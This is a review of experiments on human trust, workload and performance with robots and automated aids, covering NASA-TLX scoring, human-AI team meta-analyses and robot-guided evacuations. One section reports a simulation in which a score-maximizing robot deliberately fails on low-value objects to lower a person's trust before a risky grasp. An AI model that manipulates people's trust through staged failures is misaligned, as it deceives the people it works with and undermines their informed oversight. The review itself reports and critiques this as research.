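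According to Patton's abstract, perceived workload influenced use of the automation. The averages above fit that claim, but the regression, which estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant, doesn't support it. The number of ships and self-confidence predicted whether people turned on the aid, but trust, perceived difficulty and the workload rating did not. By these estimates, adding 13 ships roughly doubles the odds that someone uses the aid, and one more point of self-confidence cuts those odds by about a third.

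Patton's experiment was meant to separate how hard the task felt from how hard it was. Everyone did trials with 15 ships, but one group had just seen 2 ships and the other 28. Patton expected 15 ships to seem harder after 2 than after 28. The two groups gave nearly the same difficulty ratings, 3.97 and 4.15, so the experiment failed to separate perceived from actual difficulty.

Perceived workload could still matter. One person's 3 may be another person's 4, whereas a count of 28 ships is the same for everyone, so it is harder to predict behaviour from a rating. In 2010, Schwark and colleagues tried to change perceived workload directly by telling participants that certain trials would be difficult, whatever their real difficulty. Participants then agreed with an automated aid more often, but the researchers didn't check whether participants had believed them.

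These results suggest that a rescue worker would use the robot more in thick smoke, which makes the buildings harder to judge, but not necessarily when the radio gets busier. People could also switch the aid on and off in the warehouse and ship tasks, which takes some effort. Patton cites research in which people who could choose between levels of automation tended to pick one and stay with it. In the Michigan missions, the advice was always on the screen, so a busy participant could follow it without extra effort.

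### Robots that raise trust and lower workload together

In the second Michigan experiment, trust scores were higher and workload scores lower with the robot that adapted to people's priorities than with the two that didn't. This doesn't show that trust made the work easier, because the robots' advice also differed.

When a robot is unreliable, people can trust it less and find the work more demanding. Yale Scientific describes an experiment at Texas A&M University in which people polished a metal surface with a robot. They were less accurate and found the task more demanding when the robot was unreliable. In other work from Texas A&M, described in Food Processing's *Human–robot work interaction analysis*, faulty robot actions lowered people's trust. As trust fell, activity rose in several brain regions, which the researchers took as a sign of rising workload and alertness. But someone has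 to correct a robot's mistakes whether they trust it or not, so the faults could have caused both the distrust and the extra work.

A recent experiment shows how much the answer can depend on when researchers ask. Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration Through Off-Policy Evaluation*, had 19 people do four jobs at once in a NASA simulation: tracking a target, watching gauges, managing fuel and answering radio calls. A software agent could take over one job at a time. There were three versions:

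- The rule-based agent stepped in when it estimated that the person was overloaded.
- The learning agent had learned from recordings of earlier participants when to take over which job.
- The fine-tuned agent started with the same training and kept learning during the session.

Every participant worked with the rule-based agent and one of the other two. They rated their trust and workload after each 7.5-minute stretch and filled in longer questionnaires after the session.

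| Measure | Rule-based | Learning | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the session (1–5) | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| Workload during the session (1–5) | 2.71 | 2.38 | 2.99 |
| "I can rely on the AI", afterwards (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.66 | 4.00 |
| "I trust the AI", afterwards (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.33 | 3.40 |
| NASA-TLX, afterwards (0–100) | 61.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |

During the session, trust was highest and workload lowest with the learning agent. Afterwards, the fine-tuned agent scored highest on most of the positive trust statements, and also on workload. Singh and colleagues suggest that people saw the fine-tuned agent as more capable but had to work harder to follow what it was doing.

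Chance is another possible explanation. Only about half of the participants used each of the two learning agents, and no one used both. The two sets of ratings rank the agents in the same order for workload but not for trust. The three agents scored almost the same on the most direct statement, "I trust the AI".

The experiment also can't show that people trust an agent more because it tracks their workload. The learning agent mostly used the state of the four jobs, along with bodily signals such as heart rate. When Singh and colleagues tested different inputs on recorded data, adding an explicit estimate of workload helped little. The rule-based agent did monitor workload, and people trusted it least during the session.

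### Perceived performance is part of the workload score

Because the NASA-TLX includes perceived performance, its workload scores can be linked to trust even when effort doesn't change. The Michigan version has five ratings, so each counts for a fifth of an unweighted average. If people rate their performance 15 points better and the other four ratings stay the same, their workload score falls by 3 points.

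In the full weighted version, the effect depends on how often the person picked performance as a source of workload. The same 15-point improvement lowers the score by 5 points at the highest weight and has no effect at a weight of zero.

The performance rating alone can make the overall workload score correlate with trust. Suppose people who think the mission went well also trust the robot more, with a correlation of 0.5, and trust is unrelated to the other four ratings. If the five ratings vary equally and independently, trust and the overall score will have a correlation of −0.22. A researcher could easily take this as evidence that trust makes the work easier.

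The direction of the scale also matters. If a researcher replaced the standard good-to-poor scale with one where high means good and forgot to reverse the ratings before averaging, the 15-point improvement would raise the workload score by 3 points.

Singh and colleagues scored performance in the standard direction, where a higher rating means worse perceived performance. People thought they had done worse with the learning agent (34.4) than with the rule-based one (25.5), which raised the learning agent's workload score and narrowed the gap between the two. The learning agent's workload is 5.7 points lower in a plain average of all six ratings, and 8.6 points lower without the performance rating. The published overall scores are about 7 points higher than the plain averages, probably because Singh and colleagues weighted the ratings.

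Patton used a single workload rating from 1 to 5 instead of the NASA-TLX. This removes the separate performance rating, but perceived performance can still affect the workload score. The description of level 5 includes being "behind on tasks", so people who think they are doing badly have a reason to choose it.

Researchers who want to know whether trust reduces effort should therefore report the ratings separately, or at least leave out the performance rating when they compare workload with trust. Few have reported a correlation between trust and NASA-TLX scores. Most studies that measure both, including the Michigan experiments, compare only the average scores for different robots.

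The few studies that directly compare trust with overall workload have conflicting results. *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), in which people played a matching game with one of two robots, reports that higher trust went with lower workload. Patton lists a study by Chien and colleagues that found a positive correlation among American participants. Both results could be right if the tasks differed, because a hard task may make people grateful for a good robot or may make them notice a bad one's mistakes.

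### A robot that estimates trust and workload

A robot could try to manage both trust and workload by choosing how much to explain. More information can help people spot bad advice, but it takes time to read. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a program that makes this choice before each recommendation.

Participants searched for gunmen in three missions of 15 buildings each. Heavy armour made every search take 7 seconds. Light armour cut this to 3 seconds, but a participant who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds to injury. Half of the buildings held gunmen, and the robot's advice on which armour to wear was right 70% of the time. Each mission had a different level of transparency, meaning how much the robot revealed:

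- **Low:** whether it had detected gunmen, and which armour it recommended.
- **Medium:** the same, plus a bar showing how much danger its sensor had picked up.
- **High:** all of this, plus seven thermal images from inside the building.

The researchers used data from 196 people to build a model in which trust and workload are each either low or high. The program can't observe these states, so it infers them from behaviour. Accepting the advice is a sign of high trust, and a slow response is a sign of high workload. The average response time is about 0.7 seconds in the low-workload state and 3 seconds in the high one. For each building, the program works like this:

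1. It predicts how the person's trust and workload will change, given the robot's recommendation, whether its last one was right and how much it reveals.
2. It picks the level of transparency with the best expected result, counting both the time lost to bad decisions and the time spent deciding.
3. It sees whether the person accepts the advice and how quickly, and uses Bayes' rule to update its estimates.

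A single choice can greatly change the estimate of trust. In the model, a person with high trust rejects the advice 2% of the time, and a person with low trust rejects it more than 99% of the time. If the program estimates an 80% chance that trust is high and the person then rejects the advice, the estimate falls to 8%.

More information didn't always increase workload. People whose workload was already high were more likely to see it fall with medium transparency than with low. Akash and colleagues suggest that too little information left them unsure what to do. High transparency was the most likely to keep their workload high. It also often made people with high trust more likely to lose that trust, which may have been useful, since the thermal images let them see when the robot was wrong.

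The researchers then tested the program on another 197 people, using three settings that weighted good decisions and fast ones differently. High transparency, which meant always showing everything, led to the best decisions and the slowest responses. The program's results fell between those of high and low transparency on both measures. At the setting that gave good decisions the most weight, it showed the thermal images mainly to people who seemed to trust the robot a great deal. The program therefore lets a designer choose a compromise between speed and accuracy, but it didn't beat every fixed level of transparency on both.

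The model's measure of trust is also very close to acceptance, and nobody in these experiments rated their trust. This is a problem because people can have good reasons to reject advice other than low trust. When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen. Following the advice then takes 3 seconds plus a 30% chance of another 20, or 9 seconds on average, while heavy armour always takes 7. Someone who knew exactly how reliable the robot was, and had no other information, should therefore reject every recommendation of light armour. Their modelled trust would be low even if their actual trust was perfectly calibrated.

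Response time is an equally indirect measure of workload, because a person can take longer over a dangerous decision without feeling overworked. Participants responded more slowly when the robot recommended light armour, which Akash and colleagues attributed to people thinking harder about a riskier choice.

The model by Akash and colleagues can't show whether trust lightens the workload, because it treats the two as independent once the robot's action is known. They made this assumption so that they could estimate each part separately with less data, and they acknowledge that trust and workload may affect each other. A test could let the chance of moving to high workload depend on the person's current trust, and check whether that predicts response times better. It would also need trust ratings from the participants, since otherwise it would only show whether people who accept advice decide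 faster.

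## Does higher trust go with better performance or only with feeling that one did better?

In the second Michigan experiment, students trusted the adaptive robot more and thought they had performed better with it, but their measured scores didn't rise significantly. Trust may therefore be more closely related to how well people feel a mission went than to how well it actually went. To test this, researchers have to separate the several things that papers call performance.

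### Four kinds of performance

Suppose a rescue worker searches 100 buildings with a robot's advice. Researchers could record any of these:

| Measure | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's reliability | A count of its correct recommendations | 80 right |
| Perceived reliability | The worker's estimate of that figure | "About 70 right" |
| Perceived performance | The worker's view of their own or the team's success | "We got about 90 right" |
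| Team performance | A count of correct final decisions | 85 right |

Trust should correlate with perceived reliability because people base their trust partly on how reliable they think the robot is. It may correlate with perceived performance simply because the same person gives both ratings, often within minutes, and may be in a good mood or tend to mark every scale high. Only a correlation between trust and measured team performance shows that people who trust the robot more also do better.

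It also matters whose success people are rating. On the NASA-TLX, people rate their own success, and a worker might take credit for good results while blaming the robot for bad ones. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, people reported more trust in the learning agent than in the rule-based one during the session, but thought they had done worse with the learning agent.

Researchers also need to know how many buildings the worker would get right alone, since the same team score can be a gain for one worker and a loss for another.

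### A score based on each person's priorities

Because the Michigan score weights health and time by each participant's stated priorities, the same two missions can rank differently for different people:

| Invented mission | Health left | Time left | Score with 70% weight on health | Score with 30% weight on health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 10% | 66 | 34 |
| Fast | 50% | 40% | 47 | 43 |

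Scores are difficult to compare between people because the soldier finishes both missions with more health than time, which gives a higher score to the person who cares more about health. If people who care more about health also trust the robot more, trust will correlate with the score even if trust had no effect on the mission.

The Michigan researchers avoided most of this problem by comparing each person's missions with one another. But participants stated their priorities again before every mission, so a different answer could change the score even if the result stayed the same. Reporting health and time separately would show whether this happened.

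### Underestimating a reliable robot

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which people often underestimated the reliability of imperfect automation. In one of these experiments, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told people that a warehouse aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was 75% reliable for everyone. People who were told 60% or the correct 75% underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% came closer to the true figure. One explanation for the underestimates is that people expected automation to be nearly perfect and gave its mistakes too much weight.

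Recent results also strongly affect these estimates. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with automated advice. After each ship, the students learned whether the advice had been right and estimated the chance that the next advice would be right. Their estimates moved towards the true reliability but never fully caught up with it. Such a lag can also produce overestimates if the automation has just become worse.

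The model that best fitted the students as a group has two running estimates of the aid's reliability, one slow and one fast. After each result, both move part of the way towards 100% if the advice was right, or towards 0% if it was wrong. In the model, people use the slow estimate unless the two are far apart, which suggests that the automation has changed, and then they switch to the fast one. For the group that started with a 90% reliable aid, the slow estimate moved 3% of the way after each result on average, the fast one moved 35%, and the switch came at a gap of 31 points. With these settings, if both estimates start at 80%, one failure lowers the person's answer only to 78%, but a second failure in a row lowers it to 34%.

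A more accurate view of the robot doesn't necessarily improve performance. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Merritt and colleagues of how people adjusted their trust in an aid and their perception of its reliability when that reliability changed. These adjustments did not significantly predict task performance or how many of the aid's failures people caught.

### Teams that score below their automation

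A person can match a more accurate robot by accepting all of its advice, but people often do worse than that, as Bartlett and McCarley (2017) found in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, both alone and with an aid that was right 93% of the time. They knew the aid's accuracy and learned after every image whether their own answer had been right.

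People were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% of the time with the aid. They would have been right more often if they had just copied the aid.

Bartlett and McCarley measured how well people told the two kinds of image apart using *d′*, which is 0 for guessing and about 5 for near-perfect performance. It was about 2 for people alone and 3 for the aid. If two judges make independent errors and weigh their evidence in the best way, their combined *d′* is the square root of the sum of their squared *d′* values. For a person working with the aid, that is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6, which corresponds to being right about 96% of the time.

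The researchers compared the teams with seven possible strategies. The table shows how far each strategy's predicted *d′* was above or below the teams' actual *d′*, with the three experiments combined:

| Strategy | Difference in *d′* |
|---|---|
| Weigh both sources of evidence in the best way | +1.00 |
| Give both sources equal weight | +0.92 |
| Require the best amount of evidence to overrule the aid | +0.69 |
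| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
| Leave every decision to whichever is more accurate | +0.29 |
| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. People did no better with this number than without it, and winning or losing points for each answer didn't clearly help either. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have ignored the number to save effort.

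Later work found that people also use aids inefficiently in more realistic tasks. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), Boskemper and colleagues had people look for knives in X-ray images of bags, again with a 93% reliable aid. Across three experiments, they varied when the advice appeared, how certain people were about what to look for and how common knives were. People working with the aid performed most like someone who follows it half the time, an even less efficient strategy than in the dot task. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people also used an aid very inefficiently when comparing faces.

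People seem to fall furthest short of the best possible result when the aid could help most. In *Leaving money on the table* (2026), 127 people used aids of different reliability in tasks of different difficulty, and this gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People can look more efficient with a bad aid. According to the thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), the best way to use a nearly useless aid is to ignore it, so people who ignore all aids come close to the best result.

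People working with an automated aid can also outperform the aid alone. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gave students an aid that labelled bags "Danger" or "Safe". The students' *d′* with the aid was about 70% higher than the aid's own when the aid was right 70% of the time, and 11% higher when it was right 90% of the time. When the 90% aid also had labels for uncertain cases, students using it did worse than the aid alone, with a *d′* of 1.87 compared with 2.56.

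Only six students worked at each level of reliability, and none worked without the aid, so the experiment can't show how much the aid helped. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the aid, on the grounds that he must have misunderstood or ignored the instructions. An experiment that excludes people for this reason will find fewer teams that score lower than the automation alone.

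These experiments on inefficient use studied reliance, and most did not measure trust. They suggest that greater trust could improve scores when the aid is better than the person, if that trust leads people to follow more of its advice.

### Reviews of human-AI teams

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern across many tasks. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, such as diagnosing patients or spotting faked images, while teams often did well at creative work.

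The result depended on who was better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the meta-analysis figures in standard deviations, a measure of how much results usually vary. Teams did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so the results might not have applied to newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers:

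| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second figure for 2026 comes from only 171 results because few experiments tested the AI alone. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher by chance in a given experiment, and the team is compared with that higher score. The bias is smaller when one of them is much better.

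Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments that divided the work this way may also have differed from the others in other ways. If dividing the work caused the improvement, choosing which tasks to give the robot may help more than persuading people to trust it with all of them.

### A robot that plans around trust

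A robot might also improve the team's score by choosing when to ask for trust. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this with a robot arm that cleared three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team scored points as follows:

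| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People have nothing to lose by letting the robot try a bottle. They should let it try the can if they think it will succeed more than two-thirds of the time, and the glass if they think it will succeed more than three-quarters of the time. So someone who thinks the robot succeeds 70% of the time should let it take the can but not the glass.

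The data came from 222 people who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further if it had been high. People stepped in less when they trusted the robot more, especially for the glass. A model that included trust predicted these choices only slightly better than one without it, and it had more adjustable parameters.

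The robot can't see trust, so it works with probabilities:

1. It keeps a probability for each level of trust from 1 to 7.
2. It updates these probabilities according to whether the person steps in and whether the robot succeeds.
3. It predicts how each possible move would affect the person's trust and later choices.
4. It picks the move with the highest expected score over the rest of the task.

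This led the robot to start with the bottles, which people would let it move even if they had little trust in it, and to leave the glass until last. The researchers compared this robot with one that ignored trust and started with the glass, the most valuable object.

Both robots always succeeded in these tests. In an online experiment with 201 people, the robot that planned around trust scored significantly higher, and people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In a second experiment, where 20 people worked with a real robot arm, the reductions were 100% for the can and 71% for the glass.

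Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots in either experiment. Early successes raised trust more than later ones, so people who let the other robot take the glass first quickly gained trust in it. People's trust at the moment the robot reached for the glass seems to have been what mattered, and an average over the whole task would have hidden differences at that moment.

The experiments support starting with low-risk objects, but they don't show that the robot needs to estimate trust. A simple rule to move the bottles first might have worked just as well. The higher scores also depend on what the researchers chose to reward. The team scored 8 if the robot moved everything and 5 if the person moved the glass, although in both cases the table was clear and nothing had broken. Because the robot never failed, the score measured only how much people let it do.

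### When more trust makes the score worse

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try loses the team an average of 7.8 points, so the team does better if the person steps in. They allowed this robot to fail on purpose and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 points.

The robot that aimed for the best score first reached for the can to see how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles to lower the person's trust before it reached for the glass. If the person stepped in, their trust was already low, so the robot skipped the deliberate failure.

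Over 10,000 simulated runs, a robot designed to maximize trust averaged −1.65 points, worse than the −1.36 averaged by a robot designed to maximize its score. The trust-maximizing robot reached for the glass first because people were most likely to intervene at the start and prevent a failure. Even if they didn't intervene, an early failure would reduce their trust less than a later one.

The simulation shows that a robot may need to behave differently to earn the most trust than to get the best score. But the difference between the averages was small for a task in which dropping the glass loses 9 points, and Chen and colleagues did not test either robot with people. Failing on purpose is also a strange way to warn someone, which the researchers chose because their robot arm couldn't talk. A robot that can display a message could ask the person to move the glass.

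### What causes the link?

When trust does go with better performance, there are several possible reasons:

- **Success raises trust.** The mission goes well, so people trust the robot more.
- **Trust raises success.** People who trust the robot follow more of its advice, which improves the result.
- **Agreement raises both ratings.** The robot recommends what people would have chosen anyway, so they trust it and feel that they did well, whatever the result.

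In many experiments, trust ratings rise after successes and fall after failures, which is good evidence that success raises trust. A more reliable robot can also raise trust and performance separately. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people trusted a more reliable system more and accepted more of its correct advice, but they were no better at rejecting its wrong advice. Combining results from the more and less reliable systems could produce a correlation between trust and performance even if trust had no effect on what people did.

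Trust can raise success only if people rely on the robot more and the robot is better than they are. Even then, the gain may be small. If a person copies the robot in a random share of cases and decides alone in the rest, then:

team accuracy = person's accuracy + share copied × (robot's accuracy − person's accuracy)

In the dot experiments, the person was 84% accurate and the aid 93%. At those rates, copying 60% of the aid's answers instead of 50% raises the person's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Since trust is only weakly related to reliance, people who trust the aid much more might not copy even that many extra answers. An experiment with a few dozen people would probably miss such a small effect.

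Agreement is the explanation that Bhat and colleagues suggested for the second Michigan experiment. It could also mislead people about which robot is more useful. Suppose a worker would judge 70 of 100 buildings correctly alone and can choose between two robots that are each right at 80:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Both the worker and the robot are right | 70 | 50 |
| Only the robot is right | 10 | 30 |
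| Only the worker is right | 0 | 20 |
| Both are wrong | 20 | 0 |

A worker who could always tell whether the robot's judgment or their own was right would get 100 buildings right with Robot B and only 80 with Robot A. Yet Robot A may well seem more trustworthy, because it agrees with the worker at 90 buildings, while Robot B agrees at only 50.

Correlations can't separate these explanations, but experiments could, by changing one thing at a time:

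| What researchers change | What they keep the same | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether choices happen to turn out well | The advice and the information people have | Trust rises after lucky outcomes |
| What people hear about the robot's record | The advice | Scores rise if the robot is better than the person and fall if it is worse |
| How often the advice matches people's first choices | The robot's reliability | Trust and perceived performance rise even if scores don't |

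The second design also needs a measure of how often people switch to the robot's answer, to show that trust changed the score through reliance. The third design requires people to choose before they see the advice. Before showing any results, researchers should also ask some participants how well they think they did, because people who have just seen their score may repeat it.

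## Do results from simulated missions hold for physical robots and real danger?

In the Michigan missions, a participant who followed the robot's advice and encountered a gunman lost 5 points of health and moved on to the next building, but a rescue worker who did the same could die. Researchers can't expose people to that danger, and physical robots are expensive and break down, so much of the evidence on trust in robots comes from people at a screen.

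### What a mission on a screen leaves out

Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, and the risk of losing points in a game is a weak form of it. Simulated missions are also short. The three Michigan missions lasted at most 75 minutes in total, whereas a rescue team might use the same robot for years, long enough to learn where it fails or to stop checking it.

Most participants are students or people who do paid tasks online, and trained operators may react differently. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes research in which one unreliable drone in a group did not significantly lower experienced fighter pilots' trust, contrary to earlier findings. But the weak link between trust and use also appears among professionals. In a simulated task run by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, aviators' trust ratings alone were not enough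 to predict how they used the automation.

Most of these tasks also offer only two options, which changes what counts as good advice. If there are two exits and one is safe, a robot that is right 40% of the time is worse than a coin toss. If there are four exits and one is safe, the same robot is better than guessing, which succeeds 25% of the time, so a person with no other information should follow it. Rejecting bad advice also helps less with four exits, because the person still has to choose from the other three, whereas with two exits only the safe one is left.

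### The same task on a screen and in a building

In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026), 28 people did the same security job. Half worked on foot with real robots in two university buildings, and the other half worked on a screen in a copy of the buildings made from the floor plans.

Participants had to protect two servers in separate buildings from overheating and from hackers. A small wheeled robot patrolled each server room and sent an alert to the participant's phone when it detected a hacker. The hacker needed 30 seconds at the keyboard, and the participant could stop the attack by coming within a metre. Participants could also watch the robots' cameras from a monitoring room. Everyone did three 15-minute trials. The simulated character walked at the participant's measured speed.

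Trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers measured it with 14 of the 40 items on Schaefer's scale, before the first trial and after each one. With only 14 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.1 standard deviations, so trust could still have differed by a moderate amount.

The two groups differed more clearly in the kind of workload they reported than in the total. People in the real buildings reported more physical demand, and people at the screen reported more mental demand. In the last trial, overall workload was 70 out of 100 in the buildings and 58 on the screen. That difference was barely significant, and the difference across all three trials was not significant. The Michigan researchers didn't measure physical demand, but it could matter a lot in a real search.

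Some of the extra mental demand may have come from the simulation. Several people complained that their character walked too slowly, even though its speed matched their own, and said this affected their planning.

The two groups also seem to have used the robots' alerts differently, though the only evidence is what people said during the trials and in interviews afterwards. In the buildings, people tended to stay in the monitoring room and check the cameras themselves. One participant, who called the robots "glorified security cameras", wanted to spot the hackers before the alerts arrived. At the screen, more people patrolled between the rooms, spoke of the robots as assistants and confidently said they trusted the alerts.

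The two researchers who sorted these comments knew which group each person belonged to and were looking for differences, so they may have noticed the ones they expected. Counting how often people set off before an alert and how often they set off only after it would give better evidence. If the difference is real, the two groups had similar trust scores but different kinds of reliance. Measured performance was also similar in the two settings, and trust did not significantly predict it in either.

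The result for trust is consistent with earlier comparisons that Dallas and colleagues cite. Plomin and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between virtual reality, a screen and a real robot. Wijnen and colleagues found that people at first behaved less trustingly towards a robot in virtual reality than towards a real one, but the difference disappeared with experience. None of this work put participants in danger, and the hackers in the real buildings threatened only a score.

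### An emergency in a maze

Researchers can try to make a simulation feel dangerous. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited people online to find their way out of two on-screen mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. In one experiment, they could earn a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. In the other, the researchers gave them 60 seconds to "survive" and asked them to act as they would in a real emergency.

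For some participants, the robot went straight to the exit. For others, it wandered or stopped in a dead end. The table covers people who had chosen the robot for the first maze, and shows what they did and reported in the second:

| | Bonus, good robot | Bonus, failed robot | Emergency, good robot | Emergency, failed robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot again | 83% | 70% | 97% | About 50% |
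| Said they trusted it | 80% | 40% | 90% | About 36% |

When only a bonus was at stake, many people kept using a robot they no longer trusted, some out of curiosity and others because they thought a poor guide was better than none. In the emergency version, use of the robot fell along with trust. The researchers concluded that small bonuses may be a flawed way to study trust under high risk. However, the emergency version also used a different robot, with waving arms and emergency signs, so the sense of danger may not explain the whole difference.

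The correlation between trust and choosing the robot for the second maze was 0.42 in the bonus version and 0.75 in the emergency version, far above the average of about 0.15 that Patton found across studies. These correlations are higher partly because they combine results for good and failed robots. But among people whose robot had failed in the emergency version, the correlation calculated from the published counts is still about 0.67.

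How participants were asked about trust probably matters more. After finishing the maze, they reported whether they had trusted the robot when deciding whether to follow it. Someone who has just followed a robot may find it odd to say they didn't trust it.

### The fire evacuation experiment

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged an emergency in a real building. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each participant to a conference room. For half of them, it performed badly on the way. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes it entering the wrong room and circling twice.

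While each participant sat reading with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The participant opened the door to find the robot, now lit in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The door they had come in by was in another direction and had exit signs. All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it perform badly.

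Another 16 people took part in smaller follow-up tests. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and a researcher announced that it had broken down. For others, it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture. According to R&D World (2016), 37 of the 42 participants across all the tests followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit. Everyone in the main experiment followed it, so 11 of the 16 people in the follow-up tests must have too. The researchers found that people refused only if the robot made mistakes during the emergency itself, and some followed it even then.

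Thirteen people are too few to show that nobody would refuse to follow a robot that had failed. Even if one person in five would refuse, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 13 would follow it.

Participants may also have followed the robot for reasons other than trust. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers suggested that participants may have known they were safe, followed out of politeness or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. Most were students, who may trust technology more than other people do.

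Following the robot to the back exit wasn't clearly a mistake, either. The hallway participants had come through was full of smoke, and a robot that got lost on the way to a meeting room might still have had correct information about the fire's location. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust because participants could see that something was wrong with the robot's advice, but only a few of them faced that choice.

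### Later evacuation experiments

In a later experiment, researchers set off a real smoke alarm while 112 unsuspecting people were taking part in what seemed to be another study (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023, *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*). About 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. This supports the finding that people will follow a guide robot in an apparent emergency, but not the more surprising finding that they will do so just after seeing it fail.

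On a screen, far fewer people follow. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports these rates from a simulated office evacuation with remote participants:

| What the participant saw | Robot leads the way to the exit | Robots stand still and point |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
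| No earlier mistake, a crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| An earlier mistake and a crowd running the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

If the true rate in the 2016 building had been 60%, the chance of all 13 people following a robot that had failed would have been about 0.1%. The gap is unlikely to be luck, but the robots, buildings and participants also differed, so the screen may not be the only cause.

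*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that the gap may exist because danger makes people more willing to hand over responsibility, but the maze experiments don't fit this explanation well. About 85% of people chose the robot for their first maze when a bonus was at stake, but only 70% did in the emergency version, and many said they didn't want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. People in the maze experiments made this choice calmly, before the clock started, while those in the 2016 building had to decide with an alarm ringing and a robot in front of them.

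More immersive simulations may produce more realistic behaviour. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a real-world robot evacuation in virtual reality, following a preregistered plan. People's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot corresponded closely in the two settings. But the real-world evacuation was also staged, so the match doesn't show how people would behave in an actual fire. Wagner points out that participants know they are in an experiment, and that word of a fake emergency spreads quickly around a university.

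Some results from simulated evacuations still need a physical test. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) examined whether people would follow a robot that had made a mistake while a crowd ran the other way. About 12% of people in an earlier experiment had followed a silent robot. This rose to 44% when the robot said it knew the closest exit. A much longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about 7 seconds to the evacuation. The researchers planned to repeat the work with physical robots but postponed it because of the pandemic.

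### Misses and false alarms

Evacuation studies usually record whether people follow a robot, but an aid that gives alerts can fail either by missing a danger or by giving a false alarm. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, compared these errors in a simulated drone task. Sixty-eight people used an aid to watch for collisions, and the aid tended to make one kind of error or the other. False alarms are usually easier to notice than misses, because the aid makes a noise instead of staying silent. The researchers made the two equally noticeable so that noticeability couldn't explain any difference between them.

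Misses and false alarms lowered trust by a similar amount but had opposite effects on behaviour. People acted on alerts more often if the aid tended to miss dangers, and relied on the absence of an alert more often if it tended to give false alarms. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) described the same difference in behaviour 20 years earlier, also with simulated drones.

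This behaviour makes sense even for someone who trusts both aids equally. Suppose 50 of 100 approaching drones are on a collision course, and each aid makes 20 errors:

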